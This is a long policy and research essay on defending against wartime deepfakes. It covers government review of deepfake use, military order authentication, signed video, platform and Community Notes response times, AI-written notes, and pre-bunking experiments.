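Even a lawful deepfake can be a bad idea. In a 2023 report for Brookings, Byman and his co-authors warned that democracies would have strong incentives to use deepfakes in war, and proposed a code of conduct and a formal review of each planned use. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) then described the review in more detail in *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process*. They write that the US government has already considered deepfakes for information operations.

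The model is the process American agencies use to decide what to do with a newly discovered software flaw. The government can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy, or tell the manufacturer to make everyone safer. The agency that finds the flaw notifies a secretariat, which has one business day to alert contacts at ten agencies. If the agencies cannot agree, they vote, and any agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

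Any part of the government that wanted to use a deepfake would first have to submit it for review. The Defense Department and the National Security Agency would take part, and the Justice Department would check whether the use was legal. The Treasury might look at the effect on markets, and the Commerce Department at how social media companies would react. Other officials would consider only the domestic consequences, and pollsters with security clearances might estimate how the public would respond.

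Byman and colleagues imagine a proposal to release a fake video, just before the invasion of Ukraine, in which Putin boasts of fooling Russians and dismisses their casualties. One agency might argue that the video would do more damage if released after the war began. Another might object that it would mislead Americans, or that people would later disbelieve genuine American footage of Russian atrocities. Someone should also ask whether the video would turn any Russians against Putin.

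*Government Use of Deepfakes*, a March 2024 report by Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian, lists seven things to weigh: whether the fake would work, who would see it, the harm it could do, its legality, its target, its goal, and whether anyone could trace it. They conclude that democracies should generally not use deepfakes, because discovery would damage their credibility, though rare exceptions may deserve serious thought. The 2023 article gives the example of a fake in which extremist leaders tell their followers not to carry out a planned genocide.

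The credibility argument can be put as a simple inequality. Using a fake makes sense only if

s × G > d × C

where s is the chance that it works, G is the gain if it does, d is the chance that people trace it to the government, and C is the resulting loss of trust. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fake has a 10% chance of working and a 50% chance of exposure. The gain would then have to be more than five times the loss. The loss could also last for years and spread to unrelated matters, such as warnings about disease or terrorism. An exposed fake would also add to the liar's dividend.

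The argument is sensible, but nobody has measured C. A deception that never reaches the public might also do little harm to public trust. Armies have imitated enemy radio operators for generations, and this does not seem to have reduced people's trust in weather forecasts, for example. So the argument is strongest against public deepfakes of political leaders and weaker against a false order on a military network.

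The main practical objection is that a ten-agency discussion would take too long for a battalion that needs a false radio call the same night. The government could exempt tactical deceptions that civilians are unlikely to encounter, which would still need approval from two levels up under the existing rule. The review also depends on agencies submitting their fakes. Byman and colleagues admit that outsiders know little about how the process for software flaws works, beyond a document released in 2017.

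### Making sure an order is real

In military doctrine, defending against an enemy's deception is called counterdeception. Under the joint manual, intelligence agencies have the main responsibility for detecting deception. A working group of analysts and deception officers then confirms it, works out how far it has already affected plans, and proposes a response. This process suits a headquarters that can compare reports from many sources, but a platoon that has just watched a video on a phone of its president surrendering needs a faster method.

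The quickest protection is to agree beforehand which channels can carry an order. On an authenticated channel, the sender has to prove his identity with something an impostor lacks, such as a secret code or a cryptographic key. An impostor can clone a general's voice exactly and still not have the code. But the Army manual lists using the enemy's passwords among legitimate ruses, so planners on both sides should expect the enemy to steal their codes and should change them often.

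Confirming an order by a second route guards against a stolen code. If a video appears to come from headquarters, an officer calls headquarters on a separate line, using contact details he already has. If an enemy has a 10% chance of faking each route and the two are independent, he has only a 1% chance of faking both.

How well a second channel protects against a false order depends on what the officer does when nobody answers. In the Blue Republic story, the communications specialist tries other ways to reach headquarters and can't get through, but the unit stands down anyway. If the enemy can jam the second channel half the time, and officers obey the order when they get no answer, the enemy's chance of success rises from 1% to 6%. The joint deception manual recommends that attackers combine the two methods, because disrupting an enemy's communications makes it easier to insert false information.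 An officer who can't get through should therefore be more suspicious of the order.

The commander also needs to know what to do until confirmation arrives. For most fakes, the safe rule is to keep following existing orders. An announced enemy surrender is harder to handle, because the law forbids shooting people who really are surrendering. The Blue commander could have kept his men in position and told the approaching troops to halt at a distance and put down their weapons.

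Commanders can counter the crudest fake orders by telling troops in advance that no order to surrender will ever come through television, social media or a forwarded video. Soldiers then don't have to judge whether a clip looks real, so the instruction keeps working as fakes improve. However, a leader who has lost military communications could not use television to stop a hopeless battle. Armies can reduce that risk by naming several officers authorised to confirm a surrender.

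All of these procedures make sense, and some are much older than AI, but there seems to be no public trial of soldiers using them against a convincing deepfake. Ukraine's experience in 2022 doesn't count as one, because the fake was poor and people had been told to expect it. An army could run a trial cheaply by sending deepfaked orders to its own units during an exercise and counting how many obeyed.

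The procedures also protect only people inside the chain of command. Civilians have no codebook or headquarters they can use to verify an order. If a deepfake of the president tells residents to flee, soldiers nearby may know within minutes that it is fake while residents are already leaving.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires commanders to do everything feasible to check that a target is military before attacking it, and the evidence they rely on may now be a synthetic video. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose that a commander should be at least 95% sure that the material is authentic before using force in a populated area, 85% in an uninhabited one, and 70% for a reversible response without force. A 95% threshold implies that a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a missed one (0.95 ÷ 0.05), while a 70% threshold implies a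 ratio of about 2.3. No army is known to have adopted these thresholds.

### A prepared reply and signed video

Soldiers and civilians can both benefit when the person in a fake replies to it. Zelensky did so within minutes. A government can prepare by choosing a channel for the reply, telling people where to look, and naming a deputy to speak if the leader can't be reached. Jensen and Crocket suggest that leaders could also keep an electronic alibi, such as phone location data, to show where they were when a fake was supposedly filmed. That data would prove where the phone was but not what its owner said, and it would also help an enemy aim a missile.

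Signed video is meant to show that a reply is official. Software computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The president's office uses a secret key to sign a record containing the hash. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks that it matches the one in the record, and checks that the signature belongs to a certificate it trusts. With current methods, nobody can feasibly forge the signature without the key.

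Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva tested signatures that follow C2PA, the main standard for provenance data. They built a set of 12,000 AI-generated images, audio files and videos, then altered them as a platform or an attacker might. The signatures could be verified on 99.8% of unaltered files, but on none of the files that had been re-encoded as social platforms do, or compressed and cropped. Verification was quick, taking about two milliseconds for a one-minute video.

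Hidden watermarks lasted better, and the best of the three tested still showed up in 86% of files after the same treatment. Because AI generators add these watermarks, they can help expose fakes made with a cooperating company's generator, but they can't authenticate a video of a president filmed with an ordinary camera.

The result for signatures limits what people can conclude when a signature is missing. If platforms strip the signature from every copy, a genuine address and a fake one will both appear unsigned on Telegram. People would have to check the official website, as they can already do without signatures. Signing helps most if hackers take over that website without also stealing the signing key. The measurements exclude stolen keys because cryptography alone offers no defence against them.

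Advocates of signed channels argue that Ukraine could have used them to issue a verifiable denial within minutes. Ukraine issued a denial within minutes without them, and most of its audience seems to have believed it. A signature might add more for a leader whom people rarely see. It would have done little to persuade the people who insisted that Netanyahu was dead, because they thought his own office was making the fakes, and his office would hold the signing key.

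## How fast platforms respond

A government can sign its videos and deny a fake within minutes, but only platforms such as Facebook and X can label the copies already circulating there, show them to fewer people or remove them. Timing matters because a post usually gets most of its views in its first hours. In one well-documented wartime case, Meta did nothing about a fake until an outside body took it up five months later.

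### The Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings, with text presenting it as live footage from Haifa, Israel. The page claimed to be a news source and had 161,000 followers, but the person posting was in the Philippines. Iranian missiles were falling on Haifa at around that time, so the video exaggerated a real attack. The video got more than 700,000 views.

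The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts, reported in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) that Meta could automatically recognise AI only in still images, by reading the metadata that many generators attach. For video, Meta relied on the person posting to disclose the use of AI, which someone running a fake news page was unlikely to do.

The video was detected in less than a day, but the process failed at the review stage. Several commenters pointed out that it was AI-generated. Six users made nine reports, but Meta's software did not rank them high enough for a person to look at. A separate program that searches for misinformation sent the video to outside fact-checkers the same day. None of them reviewed it, which was not unusual, because Meta sends them more material than they can check.

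AFP found that a very similar video from TikTok was AI-generated, but Meta applies a fact-checker's rating only to identical or nearly identical posts. The text added to the Facebook version may have been enough to prevent a match. Weeks later, the Board found several more versions on Meta's platforms, all without labels. Looser matching would have caught more of them, but it might also have caught news reports and fact-checks that showed the same frames.

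All this happened while Meta's Crisis Policy Protocol, its set of emergency measures, was active for both countries. Meta had also declared the war a "Trending Event" to help fact-checkers find viral falsehoods. But the protocol did not change the models or thresholds that the automated systems used.

Even a prompt review might not have reduced the video's audience much. Meta's strongest label, "High Risk AI", is for AI-made material that is particularly likely to deceive the public about something important, and only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply it. The label does not reduce a post's distribution, although a fact-checker's "false" rating can. Users who try to share a labelled post may see a warning.

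The Board selected the case in November 2025. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) says the company left the video up under its policy of removing misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm. Meta also told the Board that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant, which made its own delay a reason not to label the video. When the Board asked who was behind the page, Meta investigated and disabled three accounts, which took down the page and the video. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money from its viewers.

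On 10 March 2026 the Board ruled that Meta had been right not to remove the video for its content but should have given it the "High Risk AI" label. It also made seven recommendations, which Meta has to answer but doesn't have to follow. The Board's co-chair describes the company's reply of 8 May in Mansour's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*:

| Recommendation | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
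| Write separate rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Stop depending on outside partners to spot dangerous falsehoods in a crisis | Already done |
| Show provenance data to users; mark the output of Meta's own AI tools; improve detection | Partly implemented |
| Apply high-risk labels much more often; publish the penalties for not disclosing AI | Assessing feasibility |

Meta has not committed to applying high-risk labels more often, the change that would have affected the Haifa video most directly. Mansour notes that a few earlier recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years. Meta bases its "already done" answer partly on lists of harmful claims that it reviews before critical events. Such a list could include a president's fake surrender, which Ukraine predicted two weeks in advance, but it could not include every building that someone might falsely claim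 was bombed.

A later case shows the same weakness in how Meta handles reports. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a deepfake of a Scottish councillor making an offensive remark about refugees. The councillor reported it, but according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), no human reviewed it before the Board stepped in. The post and its album had only about 5,000 views, which makes its low priority easier to understand.

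Bell (2026) notes in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* that the Board now wants Meta to prioritise AI content that users report. That would have helped with the Haifa video. It would also give people a reason to allege that content is AI-generated just to have their reports reviewed sooner, as the accounts that called the photograph of the Minab graves a fake could have done.

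### How long a Community Note takes

X relies heavily on Community Notes, which are corrections that volunteers write and rate. Meta decided in January 2025 to stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and is moving to a similar system there. Writing and rating the corrections takes time.

X's Community Notes system was slow in the first weeks of the Israel-Hamas war in October 2023. Bloomberg's *How Musk's X Is Failing To Stem the Surge of Misinformation* covers nearly 400 false posts that eventually received a note. A typical note took more than seven hours to appear, and some took as long as 70. By the first week of November, after X had improved the system, the median had fallen to just over five hours, according to ProPublica, which worked with the Tow Center.

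Community Notes on all subjects tend to take longer. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) put the median delay between March 2024 and March 2025 at 15.6 hours. A review, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), cites an average of 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience.

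De la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 widely seen posts with false or harmful claims about the hurricanes that struck the United States in autumn 2024. The posts had 111 million views in total, but only five ever received a public note, after a median of 46 hours. Half of the others had at least one proposed note that never gained enough support. The usual figures for delay leave out posts that never get a note, because they have no delay to measure.

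Part of the delay comes before anyone writes a note. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, studied 1,841 misleading posts and their 2.2 million replies. The first reply that disputed the post with a reason or evidence came after a median of six minutes, while the first note came after 9.7 hours. By then, each post had received an average of about 70 such replies.

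These replies are a useful early warning, but many people never open them. The researchers' software looked for attempts to correct a post without checking whether the correction was right, so a reply saying that Netanyahu had six fingers could have counted. Replies that linked to a fact-checking site had a much smaller lead over the first note, and only about half of them came before it.

The rest of the delay comes from waiting for ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the main calculation behind X's decision. In simplified form, a note's score is

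score = r × k ÷ (k + 9)

Here k is the number of ratings, and r is how helpful raters found the note on average, after allowing for how generous each rater usually is and for any tendency to favour notes that suit their views. A note appears publicly only if it scores at least 0.40 and passes several other tests. The 9 has the same effect as adding nine imaginary raters who found the note worthless, so that a few of the writer's friends cannot get it published.

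A note with an r of 0.6 therefore needs 18 ratings, while one with an r of 0.5 needs 36. The more raters disagree about a note, the longer it takes to get enough ratings, and wars produce plenty of disagreement. Contributors may also lose interest before then. Among older notes with a high enough r but too few ratings, Laprevotte found that 44% received no more ratings from established contributors after the first day.

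Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have published many more of them than X did. But the notes that X also published would have appeared a median of only 0.9 hours sooner.

Platforms do not necessarily respond faster in a crisis. Brookings points out that a company can move its own staff to deal with a surge, but not volunteers, and X's test for a helpful note stays the same. People can also organise against a note. An influencer asked more than 100,000 followers to vote down a correction about Hurricane Milton, and X later removed it after a surge of unhelpful ratings. De la Fuente and colleagues looked for similar interference by foreign governments and found no strong evidence that it had worked.

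### How much of the audience is left

A simple model shows what these delays cost. Suppose a post's views decay exponentially, so that in every hour it gets the same fraction of the views it has still to come. The share of views that have arrived by time t is

share = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life, the time it takes to get half of all the views. If 80% arrive within 15 hours, then 2^(−15/h) is 0.2, and h is 15 ÷ 2.32, or about 6.5 hours.

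Many posts fade much faster than this. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) estimated that the median tweet gets half its views within about 80 minutes, and that views arrive fastest 72 seconds after posting. The table shows the share of a post's audience that has already seen it when a platform acts.

| Time of action | Half-life of 6.5 hours | Half-life of 80 minutes |
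|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 41% |
| 3 hours | 27% | 79% |
| 7 hours | 53% | 97% |
| 15 hours | 80% | More than 99% |

A label added to the Haifa video after three hours would have appeared on about 510,000 of its 700,000 views under the slower curve, and on fewer than 150,000 under the faster one.

The slower curve is probably more accurate for a fake that goes viral, since each large account that shares it brings a new audience. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) supports this with data on posts that averaged nearly three million views. Notes cut later views by an estimated 13.5% and total views by 5.5%, which implies that about 41% of the views were still to come when the note appeared (5.5 ÷ 13.5). An average note on a very popular post may therefore reach twice the share of the audience that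 the 80% figure suggests.

Real posts do not gain views along a smooth curve, however. A fake can go almost unseen for a day until a celebrity or a government shares it, and in that case even a slow note would appear before most people saw the fake.

### What a note does once it appears

Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023. They estimated how each post with a public note would have performed without it by combining data from similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. After a note appeared, reposts fell by 46.1% and likes by 44.1%.

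Other research also gives good reason to believe that notes discourage sharing. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts reduces the sharing of false news* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) found that notes cut reposts by almost half. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) found a 62% reduction, and also that a note roughly doubled the odds that a post's author would delete it.

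Over a post's whole life, though, Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced reposts by only 11.6%, because most reposts happened before the note appeared. If reposts follow the slower curve, a note after one hour would prevent about 41% of them, but a note after 15 hours would prevent only 9%. Coverage matters as much as speed. In the hurricane sample, one post in ten received a note, so even instant notes would have cut sharing of the whole sample by less than 5%, assuming the posts were equally popular.

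Notes reduce sharing much more than they reduce views, so many people still see the post, but with a correction attached. Removal prevents all later views. On the slower curve, removing a post after seven hours would prevent 47% of its views, while adding a note after one hour would prevent about 12%. But nearly nine in ten of the remaining views with the early note would include the correction. With the late removal, more than half of the potential audience would already have seen the fake without one.

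Notes may also work better against some falsehoods than others. Mohammadi and colleagues describe research that found them particularly effective against rumours people want to be true, while showing related news articles worked better against rumours people dread. A false report of a missile strike can be either kind, depending on which side the viewer is on.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes, though people still decide which ones appear. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one such program for three months. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI notes more helpful on average.

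The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. The program did better on subjects such as health, where there are authoritative sources to cite, but there may be no such source yet for a new video of a burning street. When a person and the program both wrote a note on the same post, the person's note came first 66% of the time, because X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it.

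X has since given AI writers earlier access to some posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company now also uses weaker signals, such as a reply asking Grok whether a post is true. In June 2026, a tenth of the posts in the largest feed were available to AI writers within nine minutes of publication, though the median was about three hours. X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that appeared publicly. On posts where both it and someone else proposed notes that stayed up for rating, it was first 60% of the time.

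AI writers speed up the drafting of Community Notes, but the ratings still take time. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), which examines seven months of data, reports a median time to a verdict of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The greater benefit so far is probably volume. Miller and colleagues, who work on the system for X, report that the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers were introduced. More notes will also mean more mistakes, such as the note that called a genuine video of Netanyahu fake.

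### Removing the profit

Platforms can also make wartime fakes less profitable. On 3 March 2026, four days into the new Iran war, X announced that it would stop paying creators for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without saying so. Creators who do it again are permanently banned from the payment scheme. X had already stopped paying for individual posts that received a Community Note, but the new penalty covers everything the account posts.

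Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) points out that X's labelling rule applies only to videos from accounts in its payment scheme. A state propagandist who earns nothing from X can therefore ignore it. X relies on Community Notes and metadata from AI generators to find violations, but the notes are often late or absent, and a creator can remove the metadata.

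A creator who cares only about money will find an unlabelled fake worthwhile if

g > p × L

where g is the extra income from leaving off the label, p is the chance of getting caught, and L is the income lost as a result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fake earns an extra $100 and the chance of getting caught is 10%. Someone who would lose $3,000 in 90 days has an expected loss of $300 and should add the label. Someone with a new account that would lose only $200 has an expected loss of $20 and should take the risk. The rule should therefore deter established creators more than people who open accounts just to post fakes.

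Early evidence was discouraging. On 16 March, Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026) carried AFP's finding that AI-generated videos of the war were still spreading, many of them from accounts with paid blue checkmarks. X's head of product asked one account holder to label a video of the Burj Khalifa in flames. The account holder ignored him, and the video passed two million views. X would not say how many accounts it had stopped paying. Two weeks is too short for a fair test, but without that number outsiders cannot tell whether X is enforcing the rule.

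Automatic labels based on provenance data could be much faster, because a platform could add them as soon as someone uploads a file. But they work best when the uploader isn't trying to deceive anyone, and some generators attach no provenance data. The Oversight Board was also concerned by reports that only some of the output from Meta's own AI tools was properly labelled. When labelling is partial, viewers who get used to seeing labels on AI videos may assume that an unlabelled one is real.

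### Legal deadlines

The European Union's crisis powers are too slow to stop an individual fake. Under Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can act when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. A board of national regulators must first recommend action. The Commission can then require the largest platforms to assess how their services contribute to the threat, take measures against it and report back.

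Even if all this took only a day, a post on the slower curve would already have had 92% of its views. The power could still be useful in a long war, because the Commission could press a company to fix the kind of review queue that failed in the Haifa case. But the platform chooses the measures, and a war far from Europe might not meet the definition of a crisis.

Since February 2026, India's information technology rules have given platforms three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful material after an order from a court or the government. On the slower curve, a post gets 27% of its views in the first three hours and 98% in the first 36. But the three hours start with the order. If officials take four hours to notice a fake and order its removal, a platform that uses the full time will remove the post seven hours after it appeared, when it has had 53% of its views on the slower curve, or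 97% on the faster one.

A short deadline also leaves the platform little time to question the order. In a war, the government issuing the order may be a combatant. That government may know better than anyone that a video of its prime minister apologising is fake, but it also has a motive to call a genuine recording of its losses fake.

### Speed and wrongful removal

Faster removal usually means less checking. The detector in the earlier invented example flagged 180 of 200 fakes, along with 490 real videos. If a platform removed every flagged video after one hour, then on the slower curve it would prevent 90% of the views of each flagged fake, equivalent to stopping 162 fakes completely. But it would also take down all 490 real videos.

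If people review the flagged videos first, get 95% of them right and finish three hours after posting, they remove 171 fakes and wrongly remove about 25 real videos. Because the fakes come down later, removing them is equivalent to stopping 124 completely. The extra two hours let the equivalent of 38 more fakes spread but prevent the removal of about 465 real videos. On the faster curve, the equivalent of 71 more fakes spread. Review is still worthwhile in this example unless letting a fake spread does several times as much harm as removing a real video.

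A false order to evacuate along a road under fire could kill people within the hour, and a platform may be right to remove it on fairly strong suspicion. When Meta, YouTube and Twitter removed the fake Zelensky surrender video, they ran little risk of a mistake because he had already denied it himself. Footage of destruction is harder to judge, and wrongly removing it can hide evidence of a war crime. The Oversight Board preferred a label for the Haifa video partly because viewers were unlikely to respond to it with violence. Some of its members also wanted Meta to stop recommending such posts or show them to fewer people.

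A platform can also limit a post's spread while it checks whether the post is genuine. Outside the United States, some of Meta's systems already show a suspected post to fewer people until a fact-checker has looked at it. If the suspicion is wrong, the platform can restore the post's reach, and a photograph of a destroyed school will still be evidence the next day. A genuine warning of an air strike would be useless by then, so the platform needs to check warnings first.

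## Warning the public in advance

Even when a platform acts on a fake within an hour, some people have already seen it. Pre-bunking tries to reach people before the fake does, and it takes three different forms. A government can warn about one expected fake, as Ukraine did before the Zelensky surrender video. A game or short film can train people to recognise a method of deception. The third form is a general warning that deepfakes exist and are hard to spot. The success of one form is little evidence that the others will work, because a warning about a single fake gives people no reason to distrust anything else, while a general warning might make them distrust every video they see.

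### Inoculation theory

Most research on pre-bunking goes back to the American psychologist William McGuire, who developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He studied beliefs that people hold firmly but have never had to defend, such as the belief that you should brush your teeth after every meal. Because people rarely hear these beliefs challenged, they have no arguments ready when someone disputes them. McGuire's remedy was to expose people to weakened opposing arguments in advance, which he compared to a vaccine that trains the body on a weakened virus.

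A psychological inoculation has three parts. The threat is a warning that someone is about to try to mislead people, which gives them a reason to prepare. The weakened example shows them what the attempt will look like, in a form too weak to persuade them. The refutation explains what is wrong with the example, so that they have an answer when they encounter a real attempt.

McGuire's method protects one belief at a time. Nobody can write a separate warning for every falsehood, so more recent researchers have mostly taught people to recognise techniques that many falsehoods share.

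### Ukraine's warning of a fake surrender

The message that Ukrainian officials published on 2 March 2022 warned of a fake video, refuted it in advance, and came close to including a weakened example of it. It asked people to imagine seeing Zelensky announce a surrender on television and concluding that it must be true. It then explained that the video would be made with machine learning to spread panic and persuade troops to give up, and that Ukraine would not capitulate.

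Reports differ on who issued the warning. The Decoder credits the Centre for Strategic Communications and Information Security, while Holroyd and Olorunselu found much the same words in a Facebook post by Ukraine's Land Forces. The Institute of Mass Information's *Russia will use deep-fake about Ukraine's capitulation* (2022) names a third body, the Center for Countering Disinformation. Several agencies probably published the same text, which would have helped it reach more people.

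Military intelligence then issued its own warning, which Balachuk (2022) reported in *Intelligence* on 3 March. The agency described how software can animate a photograph or imitate a voice, and said its staff had used such a program to put their own faces on James Bond. This is a weakened example in McGuire's sense because it shows a harmless use of the technique. The agency also mocked the expected fake, saying that Ukrainians had already "stocked up on popcorn".

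The fake appeared two weeks later and failed, but the warning is only one possible reason. Sam Gregory of WITNESS told Holroyd and Olorunselu that Ukraine had done "a masterful job" of pre-bunking and rebutting the video, though he thought the fake was not very well made. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, speaking to Fortune (2022), stressed its poor quality and Zelensky's fast reply. Zelensky had also been filming himself in Kyiv since the invasion began, so people had seen that he was staying.

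| Possible reason for the failure | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The fake was crude | A polished version deceives people who would reject the crude one |
| Zelensky denied it quickly | People who saw it before his reply believed it more often than people who saw it afterwards |
| He had visibly stayed in Kyiv | People who had watched his recent videos rejected it more often than people who had not |
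| Officials had warned of it | People who had heard the warning rejected it more often than similar people who had not |

Nobody seems to have collected this evidence from Ukrainians at the time. Even a good survey would have had difficulty isolating the warning's effect, because those who had heard the warning probably also followed Zelensky's videos and trusted his government.

A deepfake of Vladimir Putin released the same day offers a rough comparison. In it, he announced Russia's surrender and told his soldiers to go home while they were still alive. One copy had more than 50,000 views on Twitter. Russian officials are not known to have warned of it, yet it had no known effect either. Foreign viewers also ridiculed the Zelensky video, although the warning was meant for Ukrainians. So a fake this bad would probably have failed without a warning, though a warning might have mattered much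 more against a convincing one.

An experiment could separate the effect of a warning from the effects of a crude fake and a quick denial. Researchers could invent a leader and randomly vary whether participants get a warning, whether the fake is crude or polished, and whether a denial arrives in five minutes or five hours. That makes eight groups, or sixteen if the experiment also varies whether participants have just seen the leader at his desk. In a real war, a government that sends its warning by text message could text a random half of its districts first and run a survey before texting the rest.

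### The American warning of February 2022

A month before Ukraine's warning, the United States tried to pre-empt a fake video that did not depend on AI. On 3 February 2022 American officials said that Russia was planning to stage and film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invading. They said the film would include corpses, actors playing mourners and wrecked buildings. When a reporter asked the State Department's spokesman for evidence, he replied that the evidence was the declassified intelligence he had just described. Russia denied the plan.

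Russia invaded three weeks later and did not use a film of that kind as its main justification. The warning may have made the film useless, or Russia may never have meant to release it, so it can be impossible to tell afterwards whether a warning succeeded or was mistaken.

Something similar appeared on a smaller scale on 22 February, when pro-Russian media showed burnt vehicles and bodies near Donetsk and blamed a Ukrainian bomb. Specialists consulted by Bellingcat found that one of the skulls had been cut open as in an autopsy, which suggests that the body came from a morgue.

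A dishonest government could also use advance warnings to discredit genuine evidence. If it expects real footage of a massacre to leak, it can announce that the enemy is about to release a staged video, and so benefit from the liar's dividend before the footage appears. This is harder to get away with when the warning names the place, the supposed victims and the method, because those details can turn out to be wrong. A general warning that the enemy will release a fake video could apply to almost any recording. But a government may have to reveal its sources to be more specific.

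### Warnings that are always in force

Some countries warn the public before they have intelligence about a particular fake. Sweden's civil defence brochure told readers in 2018 that the country would never give up if attacked, and that "All information to the effect that resistance is to cease is false." According to The Local's *Sweden releases updated booklet of war precautions in English* (2018), the government sent the brochure to 4.8 million households. Taiwan's Presidential Office has presented the newer Swedish wording alongside Taiwan's own, which states that, in the event of an invasion, any claim that the government has surrendered is false.

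These promises keep working however good the fakes become, as does an instruction to troops to ignore any surrender order that comes by television or social media.

They go further than such an instruction, though, because they leave no way for anyone to announce a real surrender. People might also disbelieve a real ceasefire announcement if they take it for a surrender. The promise may be worth that risk for its effect on morale and on a potential invader, but it is broader than protection against fakes requires.

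### Training people to spot a method

The experimental evidence is better for training than for either of these kinds of warning, though most of it concerns text. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five cartoon-like videos of about 90 seconds, each teaching viewers to recognise one technique: emotional manipulation, incoherent arguments, false choices, scapegoating or personal attacks.

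In six experiments with about 6,500 Americans, some participants watched one of these videos and others watched an unrelated one. All then rated ten invented social media posts, some of which used the technique. In the first five experiments, the training improved recognition of the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. It had smaller effects on how well people separated trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones (0.10 to 0.32) and on what they said they would share (0.10 to 0.22).

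The researchers also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and asked some viewers one question within a day. They compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen the advertisements, and found an effect of h = 0.09, where h measures the gap between two percentages. This was just below h = 0.10, which they had set beforehand as the smallest effect of interest, and is equivalent to at most about four and a half percentage points.

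Recognising a manipulative technique is also different from recognising a falsehood, since the manipulative posts in these experiments were not necessarily false. In a war, true reports are often frightening, and so is a genuine order to take shelter. Someone who learns to treat emotional language as a sign of deception could start to doubt both.

People may not use the training when nobody prompts them, either. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed the video on emotional language to people scrolling through a simulated feed, in four experiments with 3,832 participants. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when every post in the feed had been invented to test that one technique. The effect disappeared once the feed contained real tweets or posts using other techniques.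 The real tweets were emotional but not necessarily manipulative, so people may have had no good reason to avoid them. But a wartime feed is at least as mixed and distracting.

Researchers disagree more sharply about games such as *Bad News*, in which players spread invented falsehoods to learn how the tricks work. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of two such games. Earlier researchers had mostly compared average ratings, which can make a general rise in doubt look like better judgement. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham instead treated each point on the rating scale as a possible threshold for belief and calculated the share of true and false items above it. When the true and false items were comparable, the games had made players more likely to call everything false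 without improving their discernment.

In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and reached the opposite conclusion, that both games and videos improved discernment without adding to general doubt. Two of those colleagues, Sander van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, had also helped to develop the 2022 videos. That doesn't make the analysis wrong, and it covers far more data. But four other teams that repeated an experiment with *Bad News* found that the game lowered belief in true tweets about as much as in false ones. The evidence therefore looks better for the videos than for the games, and even the videos have modest effects.

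A newer approach is to prevent the doubt directly. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught Americans 13 groups of persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and reminded them that a claim that uses them is not necessarily false. In an experiment with 749 people, each rated 20 claims on a scale from 1 to 7, and 13 of the claims were AI-generated falsehoods.

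The gap between belief in true and false claims was 0.23 points wider after the full training than with no training, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). On claims about unfamiliar topics, it was 0.42 points wider, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.80. Belief in true claims was about 5.1 in every group, including one that got the training without the reminder, so the reminder may not be what kept that belief from falling. The result for unfamiliar claims is encouraging for wartime, when people hear about villages and regiments they know nothing about, but it needs to be replicated.

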